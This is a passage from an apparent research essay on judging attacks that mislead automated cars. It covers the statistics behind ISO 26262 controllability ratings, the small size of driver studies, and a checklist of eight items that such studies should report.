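If 20 out of 20 drivers succeed, we can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the share of drivers who would succeed is at least about 86 percent, which is below the 90 percent that C2 requires. If the true share were *p*, the chance of all 20 succeeding would be *p*^20. The largest *p* that keeps this chance at or below 5 percent is the twentieth root of 0.05, or about 0.86.

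| Drivers tested, with no failures | Share supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If one driver fails, showing 90 percent success takes 46 drivers instead of 29, and showing 99 percent takes 473 instead of 299. The guidance in ISO 26262 nonetheless treats 20 successes out of 20 as reasonable support for a C2 rating. It also states that a test for C1 may need too many people to be practical.

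By this measure, most experiments on attacks are too small to show that drivers are reliable. Aliebrahimi tested 20 drivers, and Parker and colleagues had eight in each group. Experiments of this size could reveal serious problems, because a few failures among 20 drivers would cast doubt on a 90 percent success rate. But they would not have established C2 even if every driver had succeeded.

Repeating the test with the same people doesn't solve the problem. Mole and colleagues collected thousands of responses from 19 drivers. That is a good way to study how one person's responses vary, but with so few people, we can learn little about how drivers in general differ. A driver who succeeds once may also fail the next time, so "drivers who can avoid harm" is a less definite group than the wording of the standard suggests.

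In simulation, each attack that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested caused no stop sign violations in 30 runs. Under those conditions, this rules out a true violation rate above about 10 percent for each attack, but does not show that the rate is zero.

### When nobody may be there to correct the car

Controllability assumes that someone is present and able to act. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner point out that engineers cannot count on a driver to handle exceptional situations in a fully automated car. They suggest that engineers could treat every hazard in such a car as C3.

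This is hardly debatable for a robotaxi without a steering wheel. It also matters for conditional automation, because using a response time measured in people who were watching the road would assume a timely correction from a driver who may not look up in time. Even at Level 2, some drivers are asleep or have passed out, which is one reason for every analysis to include a case where the driver never responds.

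In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) consider attacks at each level of automation separately and note that human takeover is available only at Levels 1 to 3. For Level 3, they argue that an attacker with limited knowledge of the car's software will be easier to detect, so the driver can take over. This argument is not based on measurements, and its conclusion about the driver is doubtful. The car may detect the attack and alert the driver, but if it doesn't, there is little evidence that a driver who is looking elsewhere would notice.

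### Does including the driver make the results better or worse?

Leaving the driver out of attack research overstates the risk at Level 2, because it assumes that nobody steers back. Even Chen and colleagues' slow simulated driver prevented many accidents.

Researchers would understate the risk if they assumed that drivers correct faults caused by an attack as often as they correct random ones, because an attacker can choose which faults to cause.

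Security researchers also have practical reasons to leave the driver out. They first want to know whether the automation can be misled, and a driver who corrects the car would hide the weakness. Results without a driver are also easier to reproduce and compare, because two laboratories can run the same software but can't recruit the same people. These reasons justify publishing results without a driver, but not presenting them as the risk to someone who owns the car.

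Drivers can cause crashes by taking over, as one participant in Payre and colleagues' study did, so the result without a driver is also not quite a worst case.

The most sensible approach is to treat the driver as a separate safeguard whose effect needs its own evidence. At Level 4, the main finding is the attack's result without a driver. At Level 2, that result is one end of a range of possible outcomes, and the other end should come from data on attentive drivers who faced a comparable error.

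### What a study should report

The problems above suggest eight things that a study of a misled car should report.

| Item | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Automation level | Whether anyone has to watch the road, and whether they have controls |
| Closed-loop outcome | What the whole car did, compared with runs without an attack |
| Time budget | How long it was for each type of error |
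| Response distribution | The full range of response times, including people who never responded |
| False-alarm baseline | How often the same drivers, or the same driver model, step in when the car is right |
| Surprise | Results from each person's first, unexpected error, separate from later ones |
| Other safeguards | Which were on, whether they relied on the false data, and which could override the driver |
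| Harm with and without correction | Both results, including any harm that the corrections caused |

The time budget is probably the easiest to add, because a closed-loop simulation already records when the error began and when the car left its lane or hit something. If a paper reports it, other researchers can later apply better data on drivers without repeating the attack.

Researchers should time the driver's first action from the start of the error and keep measuring until the danger has passed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* analyses 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and finds that drivers often begin to brake or steer while the system is still on. A study that counts disengagement as the driver's response would therefore overstate many drivers' response times. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision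 kept falling after the system had disengaged, so a study that stops measuring at disengagement would also miss the most dangerous part.

The false-alarm baseline matters for simulated drivers as much as for real ones. A driver model that takes over at every small deviation will correct nearly every error, just as viewers who flag every road scene will catch every altered one. Researchers can easily check for this by running the same model on a car that nobody has misled and counting its interventions. Nascimento and colleagues' design, with almost as many normal runs as faulty ones, would suit this check well.

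Testing surprised drivers takes the most participants, because every type of error needs a new group of people. Showing that 90 percent of surprised drivers can correct an error takes at least 29 people, all of whom must succeed. Covering all 28 steering failures used by Mole and colleagues would take at least 812. A more realistic plan is to test surprised drivers on one or two important errors, use practised drivers for the rest, and report how much slower the surprised group was.

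For the last item, suppose a misled car leaves its lane in 60 of 100 closed-loop runs without a driver. With a time budget of 2 seconds, the rates calculated earlier give about one departure with practised drivers and about 58 with surprised drivers, who are one second slower. With a budget of 5 seconds, they give less than one and about nine departures respectively. The count without a driver is 60 in both cases, although surprised drivers would prevent most departures with the longer budget and hardly any with the shorter one.
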